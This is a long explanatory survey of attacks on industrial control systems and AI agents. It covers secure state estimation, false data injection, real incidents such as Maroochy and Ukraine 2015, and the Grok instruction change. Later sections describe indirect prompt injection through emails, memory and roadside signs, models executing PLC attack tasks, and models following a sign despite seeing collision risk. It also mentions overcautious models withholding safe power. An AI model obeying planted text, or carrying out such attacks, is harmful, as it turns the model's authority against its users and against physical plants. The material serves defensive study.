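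A pair that passes may still include the false gauge, but only if its readings have stayed close enough to the truth to do little harm. Over a long enough period, the average error is very likely to be no worse than it would be, in the worst case, if the defender had known which sensors were attacked and discarded them. No method can guarantee better, since the attacker can always make his sensors useless by having them report zero.

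Luo, Pajic and Zavlanos (2019) note in *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* that an attack can go unidentified if noise hides its effect. If the tank's gauges have a few centimetres of noise, an attacker might be able to shift the estimate by centimetres, but could not hide a four-metre rise by falsifying a single gauge.

An attacker may also corrupt the actuators, so that the valves don't do what the controller ordered. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact condition for recovering the system's state when *r* actuators and *s* sensors are corrupted. After the defender removes any 2*s* sensors and treats the inputs to any 2*r* actuators as unknown, the remaining readings must still determine the state. As before, fewer than half the sensors can be corrupt, but in some plants every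 actuator can be. The tank is one such plant because an uncorrupted gauge shows the level whatever the inlet valve has been doing, though knowing the level doesn't restore control of the valve.

For nonlinear plants, *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha, 2020) proves only a sufficient condition. It again requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls, and it also requires estimators whose errors stay bounded when the false data are bounded.

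### False data that fit the model

Electricity grids have many more meters than unknowns, and operators use the extra readings to find faulty meters. In the simplest version, a control centre models its readings as *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* describes the state of the grid, the matrix *H* follows from the layout of the lines, and *e* here is ordinary meter error. The centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings and computes the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. A large residual suggests a bad meter.

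Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some false data leave no trace in this test. If the false data equal *Hc*, where *c* is some change in the state, the estimate moves by *c* and

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The false data leave the residual unchanged. The altered readings match a different but possible state of the grid, so a test of whether they agree with each other cannot detect the change. Making the test stricter would reject more genuine readings without catching this kind of false data.

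Such an attack is difficult because the attacker has to know how the grid is configured and alter the readings of several meters in a coordinated way before the estimator uses them, but the number of meters can be small. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that falsifying one chosen variable usually took ten. This is consistent with the half limit, because the limit applies to the meters that register the variable, not to every meter in the grid. If only ten do, the general condition allows at most four of them to be false, and an attacker who controls all ten leaves no inconsistency. The other 1,112 meters don't help expose the attack, even if they are perfectly accurate.

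The 2009 proof used a simplified, linear model of power flow. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the limit to the nonlinear equations of alternating current and illustrates it on simulated grids of 14 to 200 nodes. The paper treats the readings that some real state could produce as a surface, and the residual as the distance from it. False readings on or very near the surface pass, however they were produced. The limit therefore doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows about the grid, and keeping the model secret is a weaker defence than the 2009 result might suggest. Xiao and Weng conclude that operators need defences beyond consistency checks.

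### Watermarks against replayed readings

A recording of earlier sensor readings also fits the model, because the plant produced them. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) explains that readings replayed from a steady period have the right statistics and can pass ordinary detectors. Mo and Sinopoli had studied the problem in 2009, before Stuxnet's replay drew researchers' attention to it. Their work led to physical watermarking, which adds a small, secret, random signal to the controller's commands. Live readings respond to the current signal, while a recording contains only the response to an earlier one.

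At the tank, the controller could vary the inflow slightly each minute, so that the level changes by an extra random amount *w* that only the controller knows. After subtracting the changes it expected anyway, it multiplies each measured change by *w* and averages the products over *N* minutes. If the gauge is live, the average settles near σ*w*², the variance of the watermark. If the gauge is replaying a recording, the average settles near zero. The gap between the two, measured in standard errors, is roughly

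√*N* × σ*w* / σ*v*

where σ*v* is the typical size of the noise in the measured changes. With invented figures of 5 cm for the noise and 1 cm for the watermark, a gap of three standard errors takes 225 minutes. A 2 cm watermark needs only 56 minutes, but it adds four times as much variance to the inflow.

Detecting attacks this way disturbs the plant every day, even when there is no attack. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) selects the signal by trading off detection against a standard measure of control performance, with weights that the operator chooses. Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, reduce the loss of performance by designing the controller and the watermark together, and demonstrate this on a simplified chemical system with three tanks.

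Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend the idea from replayed readings to other false readings. In their scheme, a sensor that doesn't know the random signal can't distort its reports significantly without being detected. The signal must stay secret, because an attacker who can read the commands could calculate the right response and forge it. Stuxnet intercepted the commands at Natanz, so a watermark generated and checked on the infected controller would have been a poor safeguard.

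### Sensors that share a path

The theorems are stated in terms of individual sensors, but an attacker often takes over a component that carries data from several. Fawzi and colleagues note that a false reading can come from the sensor itself or from the link between the sensor and the receiver. A system with five gauges can tolerate two false ones. If three of the five report through one network switch, an attacker who controls the switch can falsify a majority of the readings after a single break-in.

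Suppose a plant relies on a majority vote of three gauges, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of corrupting each one. His chance of corrupting at least two is about 0.03%. If all three gauges report through one switch that he also has a 1% chance of taking over, his chance of controlling the vote is at least 1%, more than thirty times higher. Adding a hundred more gauges to the same switch would not bring it below 1%. A useful measure of tolerance is therefore the number of separate break-ins needed to control a majority. One break-in can be enough even when every gauge has its own cable, for example if all of them receive the same software update.

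### AI agents that check shared evidence

The same problem arises when one program checks another. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies AI agents that manage an electricity distribution grid with many solar installations. The installations send requests to export more power, which would raise the voltage nearby. An agent proposes how much to allow, and a separate program, called a gate, calculates the resulting voltage and approves the proposal only if the voltage stays within the limit. If the agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the grid, a false estimate can make a dangerous proposal look safe to both.

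Xia simulated a standard test grid of 123 nodes with 26 solar installations and hid its true state from the agents and the gates. The test was deliberately hard, with all 1,654 requests close to the voltage limit. In the main attack, the attacker knew the operator's model and controlled all the readings that the solar equipment sent through its cloud service, but couldn't alter the smart meters. Few other instruments measured the same quantities as the solar readings, so when a typical solar reading changed by 1 kW, the estimate moved by about 0.99 kW, leaving a residual of only 0.01 kW.

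Without an attack, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in this test. The attack reversed that:

| What the gate relied on | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shared estimate, with a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, after reading the solar channel again | 94% | 3% |
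| Four smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Four smart meters, used to recalculate the voltage, plus a small trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

Querying the compromised channel again was almost useless because the attacker answered the second query too. Separate meters worked much better, but only when their readings could override the estimate. In this direct check, the gate added the expected voltage rise from the request to a meter's reading and compared the sum with the limit. Xia also fed the same four readings into the estimator. With both methods tuned to reject safe requests at the same rate, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The estimator blended the true readings with the false ones, which typically removed only about a sixth of the error.

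The new gate was built to be an independent check, but it used the solar units' own reports to predict how much the voltage would rise. Attacks designed for the gate could falsify those reports to shrink the prediction, and it approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia removed this dependence by basing the prediction on the operator's own commands. Adapted attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests past the revised gate, compared with 78% for the estimator with the extra meters.

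Xia then ran 1,500 trials in which three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, made the decisions and could choose whether to consult the smart meters. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had, but they didn't. With no gate in place, they read the meters in 89% to 100% of trials, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack broke the limit. A simple script that trusted the estimate broke it every time. But the models were cautious and released only 68% to 76% of the power that was safe to release.

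However, the models' checks were voluntary. When the data included a note that verification was unnecessary, the models approved three of 87 unsafe requests in full, and the enforced gate stopped all three. In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool and did so in 93% to 100% of trials. Requiring them to call it did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly passed. Most of these came from errors in the records of which electrical phase each customer is on. The smart meters also depend on those records, although they are independent of the solar channel.

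The study covers one simulated grid and one family of models, and its attackers didn't adapt to the models' own checks. It tests an agent against a checker, not a vote among agents, but the same argument applies to a vote. Ten agents that agree after reading the same false estimate provide no more evidence about the grid than one agent does.

### Corrupted rewards

Some agents also learn what to aim for from a channel. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward and learns to act so as to collect more of it. A false gauge distorts such an agent's beliefs about the world, while a false reward distorts its idea of which outcomes are good. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat hijacked channels, broken sensors and deceived supervisors as one problem. If *R*(*i*) is the true reward in situation *i*,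 the agent observes

*R*′(*i*) = *Dᵢ*(*R*(*i*))

where *Dᵢ* is whatever distortion applies in that situation. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the truth. If any rewards and any distortions are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mirror world replaces each true reward *R* with 1 − *R* and changes the distortion so that the observed rewards stay the same. As with the two groups of sensors, the agent sees the same data in both cases, so it behaves identically, and the more true reward it earns in one world, the less it earns in the other. The robot may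 avoid the shower and bake cakes, but the reward for cakes could be the false one.

Limiting the amount of false data does not by itself protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which the agent knows that at most a few situations are corrupt and that good ones are plentiful, and still does almost as badly as possible. It fails because it observes the reward for each situation only while in that situation, so no second source can contradict a false reward. The agent can reduce the risk by choosing at random among the situations that look good instead of always seeking the highest reward. If a hundred situations look equally good and one is corrupt, a uniform choice lands on the corrupt one 1% of the time.

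Independent feedback gives a stronger result. Suppose the agent can learn about the shower while standing elsewhere, from stories about how people live or from a person's occasional careful evaluation. If at most *q* situations corrupt the agent's observations, it can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each one from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2*q* situations. In the second case, at most *q* of the observations of each reward are false, so most of them are true, as in the gauge example.

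The theorem suits errors that depend on where the agent is, such as a sensor that fails in the shower. Everitt and colleagues note that an irrational supervisor or a mistaken evaluation probably calls for different assumptions. A supervisor with a fixed misconception about showers will give false evaluations of them wherever the robot is, and so will an attacker who writes the supervisor's evaluations.

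## Altered commands, setpoints and standing instructions

An attacker who can send a system commands does not need to falsify its readings. If he raises the tank's setpoint from 5 m to 9.5 m, the controller opens the inlet valve and the level rises 1 m an hour, reaching 8 m after three hours. The trip then shuts off the inflow, so the tank is fuller than it should be but does not spill. The controller keeps its own valve open because 8 m is still below the setpoint.

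A smaller change to the setpoint can be more dangerous. A setpoint of 7.9 m does not trigger the trip, so the tank can stay at that level until someone notices. If the inlet valve then jams open, the operators have six minutes before the trip acts, instead of the previous three hours.

A changed setpoint, unlike a false reading, leaves the gauge accurate, so anyone who looks at the display can see both the high level and the wrong target. To stop the attack, someone has to look at the display and be able to command the valve through a channel the attacker hasn't taken over.

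### Maroochy Shire, 2000

The first widely known malicious break-in to a control system happened in Maroochy Shire, a rural district of Queensland, Australia. Abrams and Weiss reconstruct it, largely from court records, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*.

A small computer at each of the shire's 142 sewage pumping stations started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms and took instructions by radio from a control centre. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. In January 2000 the shire council turned him down for a job. Over the next three months pumps didn't run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations dropped out of contact.

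The engineers first suspected installation errors and reinstalled the software, but the settings at the stations kept changing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) explains that the system kept no log, so they had little chance of seeing why. A Hunter Watertech employee then began recording all the radio traffic, and the recordings pointed to station 14. He checked the station in person, found it working properly, and concluded that another computer was using its number. He renumbered the real station as 3, so that any later message from 14 had to be false. On 16 March he blocked those messages, but he then briefly lost his own access to the network, and the intruder carried on as station 1.

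Boden had a station computer of the same type, a two-way radio and the contractor's configuration program. These let him send messages under any station number, and the system apparently required no other proof of identity.

The central computer could no longer run the stations properly, so the council sent workers to operate pumps by hand, but they couldn't keep up. Idaho National Laboratory dates the worst failure to 26 March, when about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran along more than 500 m of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. The attacks stopped only when police arrested Boden. On the evening of 23 April, someone using the number of station 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. About an hour later, officers searched Boden's car and found the equipment, with its number set to 4. Abrams and Weiss say in their opening summary that a policeman stopped him by chance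 for a traffic offence, but according to the court evidence they describe later, he was already under surveillance. Boden received a two-year sentence.

The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, clean-up and security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Even with the attacker gone, the number of faults did not return to normal until October. Months of false commands had left wrong settings throughout the system that someone had to find and correct.

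### The Ukrainian power cut of December 2015

Proper authentication would have made Boden's false station numbers useless, but it offers less protection against an attacker who has stolen a genuine login. On 23 December 2015, attackers with stolen logins cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine.

CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official American account, is based on interviews with staff at the affected organisations because the investigators could not examine the technical evidence. Several attackers remotely opened breakers at the three companies, starting within 30 minutes of each other. They used the companies' own remote-access tools and control software, and the companies believe the attackers had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state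 hackers.

Early reports blamed malware for the Ukrainian outage because investigators had found two malicious programs on the power companies' computers. SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the American power industry's information-sharing centre, rejected that explanation in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Neither program contained the components needed to cause the outage. The attackers had spent more than six months inside the networks and had learned to use three different control systems. They then worked from the operators' screens to open breakers, which were working correctly, and took at least 27 substations offline. In a second attack on Ukraine's grid a year after the first, malware sent the breaker commands without a person at the screen.

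The attackers also worked hard to delay the recovery. They locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers, and corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed a breaker even from a restored workstation. They scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off and made thousands of calls to at least one company's call centre. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. When the American team reported two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints.

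Manual operation worked because people could still operate the equipment without the remote controls. A company that had automated its substations and laid off its field crews would have had to wait for new devices. CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", and such a plan needs a way to operate the equipment without that system. SANS and E-ISAC also suggest allowing each workstation to operate only part of the grid, so that a hijacked one can open only the breakers in that part. The same restriction would suit an AI agent doing a dispatcher's job, and it would work whether or not the agent noticed that anything was wrong.

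### A Norwegian dam and a disputed case in Florida

Some attackers need far less preparation. On 7 April 2025 someone fully opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and it stayed open for four hours. The control panel was easy to reach over the web and had a weak password, according to heise's *Cyberattack*. The dam's owner discovered the intrusion the same day, and operators stopped the flow. The authorities heard about it three days later.

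The effects were slight. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack*, citing a Norwegian energy news outlet, puts the extra flow at 497 litres a second, in a riverbed that could carry 20,000. About seven million litres escaped. Nobody was hurt, and Water Power Magazine says the dam mainly serves fish farming. The attackers gave the most extreme command the valve could carry out, but the river stayed safe because the valve's size, which nobody can change over a network, limited the flow.

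In August the head of Norway's police security service, Beate Gangås, cited the incident as an example of a change in activity by "pro-Russian cyber actors". Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025) calls this the first time Norway had officially attributed the attack to Russia, although "pro-Russian" is a broader term than "Russian state". A video of the attack appeared on Telegram the same day it took place, so the attackers may have wanted publicity more than damage.

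It is doubtful that anyone attacked the water treatment plant at Oldsmar, Florida, although lists of such attacks usually include it. On 5 February 2021 an operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and put it back. Water plants add a little of this chemical to control acidity, but large amounts burn the skin. The county sheriff announced that an intruder had come in through remote-access software. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* (2025) also treats the event as an attack and identifies six techniques in it. According to the study, the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels, and officials thought the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply.

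The other account came out in 2023, when Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, said that no outsider had been involved and that the operator who reported the change had probably made it himself by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. That doesn't prove Braithwaite right, but after two years of investigation it makes Oldsmar poor evidence of what outsiders can do to a water plant. It is more useful as evidence about setpoints, because on either account the software apparently accepted a dose 111 times the normal one, and the first safeguard to work was a person watching the screen.

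### Attackers with AI

Boden needed two years' experience with the system he attacked, and the attackers in Ukraine needed months of study, but AI may reduce both requirements. On 19 August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens controllers in the United States. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses and look like ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies said this was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required".

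The advisory described reconnaissance and preparation, with no physical damage so far, and did not say who was responsible. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that this was the first half of an operation and that the second half would take little effort. He also said that most users of exposed controllers don't know the devices are exposed, because an outside supplier set up the connection.

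Laboratory tests suggest that AI agents can carry out much of an attack on industrial control systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on trials by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

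*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture, including of failed attempts. The researchers connected four commercial controllers from different makers to simulated industrial processes. They gave an AI agent network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful condition to cause. The agent did not know how to communicate with the controller or which of the stored values mattered. It had an hour and 100 actions, and it succeeded only if it held the harmful condition for 30 continuous seconds. The researchers judged success from a separate record of the process rather than from the agent's claims.

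Five models made 240 attempts and succeeded in 75, or 31%. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, while each of the other four models succeeded in 5 to 15. All five are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so current models probably succeed more often. Booz Allen's perfect score can't be compared with these results because the two tests used different tasks.

In 98 attempts the agent never managed to read any data from the controller. Most of the other failures came after the agent had succeeded in changing a value that the process depended on:

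| Simulated process | Condition to hold for 30 seconds | Attempts that changed a relevant value | Attempts that held the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | 34 | 25 |
| Heating | Temperature above 130°C | 36 | 20 |
| Mixing and evaporation | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | 34 | 19 |
| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | 33 | 11 |

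Changing a value often has no lasting effect because the controller is still running. Its program may overwrite the new value on the next cycle or push the process back towards normal. Protective rules may also intervene. In the heating process, for example, a trip forced cooling above 135°C, so the agent had to hold the temperature within a 5°C band to avoid triggering it. Where a condition involved several linked quantities, an agent that forced one up could easily push another out of range. Of the 115 attempts that kept a process in an abnormal state for five seconds, 40 never reached the full 30 seconds.

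The single tank had the same gap in protection as the 7.9 m setpoint. Its protection forced the level down once it reached 90%, but the attacker only needed to keep it above 85%, and three-quarters of the agents that changed a relevant value succeeded. Zhou and colleagues recommend guarding against whole regions of dangerous operation, including dangerous combinations of values, rather than only extreme values. Where the stakes justify it, they also recommend safety mechanisms that do not depend on values an attacker can change through the same connection.

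The agents also got further when they had more help. In one further test, all the processes ran behind a common interface, and all 60 attempts changed a relevant value, although only half maintained the harmful condition. In another, the agents saw more detail about the state of the process, and their success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%. A plant's monitoring data can therefore help an intruder who also has permission to change settings. Zhou and colleagues think unfamiliar equipment slows attackers for now, but advise plants not to treat it as a lasting defence.

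Their processes were simulated, with no operator who might have stepped in, as one did at Oldsmar. Each agent also started with a working connection to the controller, but a real attacker would have to obtain that connection first.

### The change to Grok's instructions

An AI agent's standing instructions are its closest equivalent to a setpoint. In May 2025, someone changed those of Grok, a widely used chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

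xAI's explanation was that at about 3:15 on the morning of 14 May, Pacific time, there had been "an unauthorized modification" to the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. Nothing in this account involves the model's weights. A few lines of text had been enough, and xAI undid the damage by reversing them.

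xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's standing instructions, but said somebody had "circumvented" it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the instructions this way. xAI also said it would publish the instructions and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

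A review that nobody can skip makes it harder for one person to change the instructions alone. Monitoring shortens the time a bad instruction stays in force. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders look for strange ones, but they have to trust that Grok is running the published text.

xAI did not say who had made the change, why, or how they had got past the review. Its promise to restrict its own employees suggests an insider. If so, the person may have had a perfectly genuine login, and better authentication would have made no difference. Outsiders can sometimes reach standing instructions too. In July 2025 a stranger's destructive instructions went out in an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q.

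Ranking the sources of instructions would not have protected Grok, because the change came through the developer's channel. People noticed it quickly because it was so clumsy that Grok brought up South African politics in answers about baseball. A change that affected only answers about South African politics could have lasted much longer, just as an altered setpoint of 7.9 m can go unnoticed for longer than one of 9.5 m.

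### Whether an agent would refuse

An ordinary controller cannot judge whether a command is sensible, so it carries out any command in the right format and within its programmed range, which is all the attackers in these cases needed. An AI agent might refuse a command that makes no sense. If it has been told that the tank has a trip at 8 m, it could question a setpoint of 9.5 m and ask the operator to confirm it by another route. An order to disconnect 27 substations in one afternoon, or to multiply a chemical dose by 111, should look just as odd. On this view, a well-trained agent adds a barrier that Maroochy's pumping stations did not have.

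Some evidence supports this. The Claude models in Xia's simulated power grid usually consulted independent meters even though they didn't have to. Under the main attack, they did not approve anything that broke the voltage limit.

However, refusal protects only against orders that pass through the agent. The attackers in Ukraine operated the breakers from the control software, and the agents in PLCBench wrote directly to the controller. An AI supervisor above that controller would not have received any order it could refuse. If its readings were accurate, it might have noticed the consequences afterwards and tried to reverse them.

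An attacker may also be able to ask more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent refuses a harmful order 99% of the time and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A real agent's refusals are not statistically independent, and a hundred suspicious orders should alert somebody. But researchers have found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get models to do what they would normally refuse, and some work on robots that language models control. A safety trip doesn't have this weakness, because its logic doesn't depend on how someone words a request.

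Harmful orders that look harmless are a harder problem. Raising the tank's setpoint by 10 cm is routine. If an attacker does it every day, the level goes from 5 m to 7.9 m in 29 days, and an agent that judges each order separately has no reason to object to any of them. The agent has to work out the orders' combined physical effect, and the evidence that current systems can do so is mixed. The robots in the EnvTrap experiments usually caused an accident in the rearranged rooms, although their instructions contained nothing to refuse. Those robots used mostly older and smaller models than Xia's, and they had no meter to consult or stated limit to check. The difference suggests that agents do better when they are told which quantity matters and have an accurate way to measure it.

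PLCBench allows a rougher test of refusal itself, with AI models as the attackers. Zhou and colleagues counted explicit refusals as failures, but when all the processes shared one interface, all five models changed a relevant value in every attempt, so no refusal came early enough to prevent the change. That is discouraging for anyone who relies on models to refuse attacks on plants. However, the models may have complied partly because they were working in a laboratory sandbox and because a goal such as a level above 85% can pass for an ordinary engineering target. Many orders that an attacker might send to an agent in a real plant can also pass for ordinary targets.

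Refusal also has drawbacks. Xia's cautious models held back a lot of power that was safe to release. A grid dispatcher sometimes has to cut off thousands of customers to save the rest of the network, and an agent that refuses such an order could turn a local fault into a wide blackout. An agent that often overrules its operators is also less corrigible. Asking for confirmation is a reasonable compromise when there is time, provided the reply comes through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

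A fixed limit in the controller avoids some of these difficulties. If the controller accepts from the agent only setpoints between 3 m and 6 m, it always rejects 9.5 m, however persuasive the attacker was. It also rejects 7.9 m, which the trip would let through, and it stops the daily 10 cm increases after ten days. But someone has to choose the range in advance and change it by hand when the plant has a good reason to go outside it. The limit also fails against an attacker who can write to the controller directly, as Boden could, because that attacker can change the range as well as the setpoint.

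## Text that an agent mistakes for orders

A fixed range of setpoints limits what a hijacked agent can do to the tank, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking. An AI agent can be easier to hijack than an ordinary controller, because the attacker may not need a channel meant for orders. The tank's controller stores the gauge reading and the setpoint in separate places, so no gauge reading can change the setpoint. At Maroochy, Boden needed a radio and the configuration program before he could send any orders.

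A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of every document it opens as one sequence of text, and it works out its next action from the whole sequence. Developers label each part with its source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes separate roles for the system's administrator, the application's developer, the user and the results of tools. But the labels are also part of the sequence, and the model respects them only because it has learned to. One type of attack tested in the paper places a fake system message inside text from a lower-ranked role.

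Robots used to take structured goals, sensor data and commands through fixed interfaces, so they did not mistake text for orders. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that robots built on language models may also read signs, web pages, their own stored notes and messages from other robots. Anyone who can write text in one of these places may be able to move the robot without tampering with its motors or network.

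### From planted text to an action

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile text and indirect when an attacker leaves it in material the agent will read. Indirect injection matters more for hijacking because the user is the victim.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a typical case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls a tool that returns the inbox, which includes a marketing email containing instructions planted by an attacker. In Siu and colleagues' formula, the planted text enters through *Tr*, the record of what the agent has done and observed. If the model mistakes this text for an instruction, it changes its plan, tells the mail service to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, and leaves that message out of the summary. The mail service carries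 out the command because it comes from the user's assistant, with the user's permissions. The user reads an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

An agent that mistakes text for orders can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The attacker never logs in to anything, and checking the agent's identity doesn't help because the agent is genuine.

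This scenario was one of 41 in a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant.

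The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants could read the agent's conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause. However, they had only one turn to cause it, whereas a real attacker might build up to it over several. The models also date from 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. This pattern is more likely than the rates to hold for newer models.

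### Instructions that stay in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and these notes can carry a hijack into later sessions. Suppose the agent at the tank reads a supplier's delivery note containing planted text that leads it to record a false rule about that supplier's deliveries. The text has now moved from *Tr* to *M*, the agent's memory, so deleting the delivery note doesn't remove the rule. In the next session, the agent reads the rule as its own earlier conclusion, and unless the memory system recorded where the rule came from, nothing shows that an outsider wrote it.

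Memory also lets hostile text take effect in a later session that has more authority. An agent that summarises documents in the morning may have no access to the tank. But if it shares its notes with the agent that sets the level in the afternoon, text that was harmless in the first session can affect a valve in the second. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on hijacked robots, lists robot memory and other agents among the routes for hostile text. Dziemian and colleagues also cite work on injections that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.

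There is less evidence on attacks through an agent's memory than on attacks through documents and signs. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and similar agents and found that memory was among the least studied routes. They warn against judging a route's risk by how much it has been studied.

The obvious remedy is to record where each note came from and keep outsiders' text out of the part of the sequence that carries orders. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) advises that if an agent keeps its history from one call to the next, the parts derived from untrusted data should stay out of the later call's context. This makes memory less useful, because much of what is worth remembering, such as a supplier's usual delivery times, comes from outsiders. An operator who discovers an injection late also has to find every note it influenced, much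 as the engineers at Maroochy had to find the wrong settings that Boden left behind.

### Signs that redirect robots and vehicles

A model can receive text through a camera as easily as through an email, so a sign can mislead even a robot that foresees an accident. In EnvTrap, by contrast, the rearranged rooms contained no message, and the robots failed because they didn't foresee an accident.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed and simulated signs on systems that use a vision-language model to choose their actions. They assumed an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software but can place text where its camera will see it. Their first signs, which had simple commands in plain colours, often failed. They then wrote a program that used one set of images to search for more effective wording and colours, and they tested the results on images the program had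 not used.

They used three existing applications. In the first, a drone must make an emergency landing and choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The second, DriveLM, is a driving system, which in a typical scene has stopped for pedestrians on a crossing. The third, CloudTrack, is a tracker that helps a drone find a particular car, here a police patrol car, and the attacker tries to make it pick a civilian one. The researchers also built a small robotic vehicle and parked another vehicle in front of it, so that the right decision was to stop. The table gives the share of decisions that matched what the attacker wanted, for two models:

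| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the attacker's choice even without a sign, so the signs added only 18 percentage points to its errors in driving. GPT-4o rarely made mistakes without a sign, and Burbano and colleagues suggest that it was easier to mislead because it reads text better. In a flight simulation where the camera's view changed continuously, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with one. The researchers used only just over a hundred images in all, and both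 models date from 2024.

In one test with the real vehicle, GPT-4o identified the obstacle in its explanation and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to move forward anyway. It recognized the danger but gave more weight to a stranger's sign.

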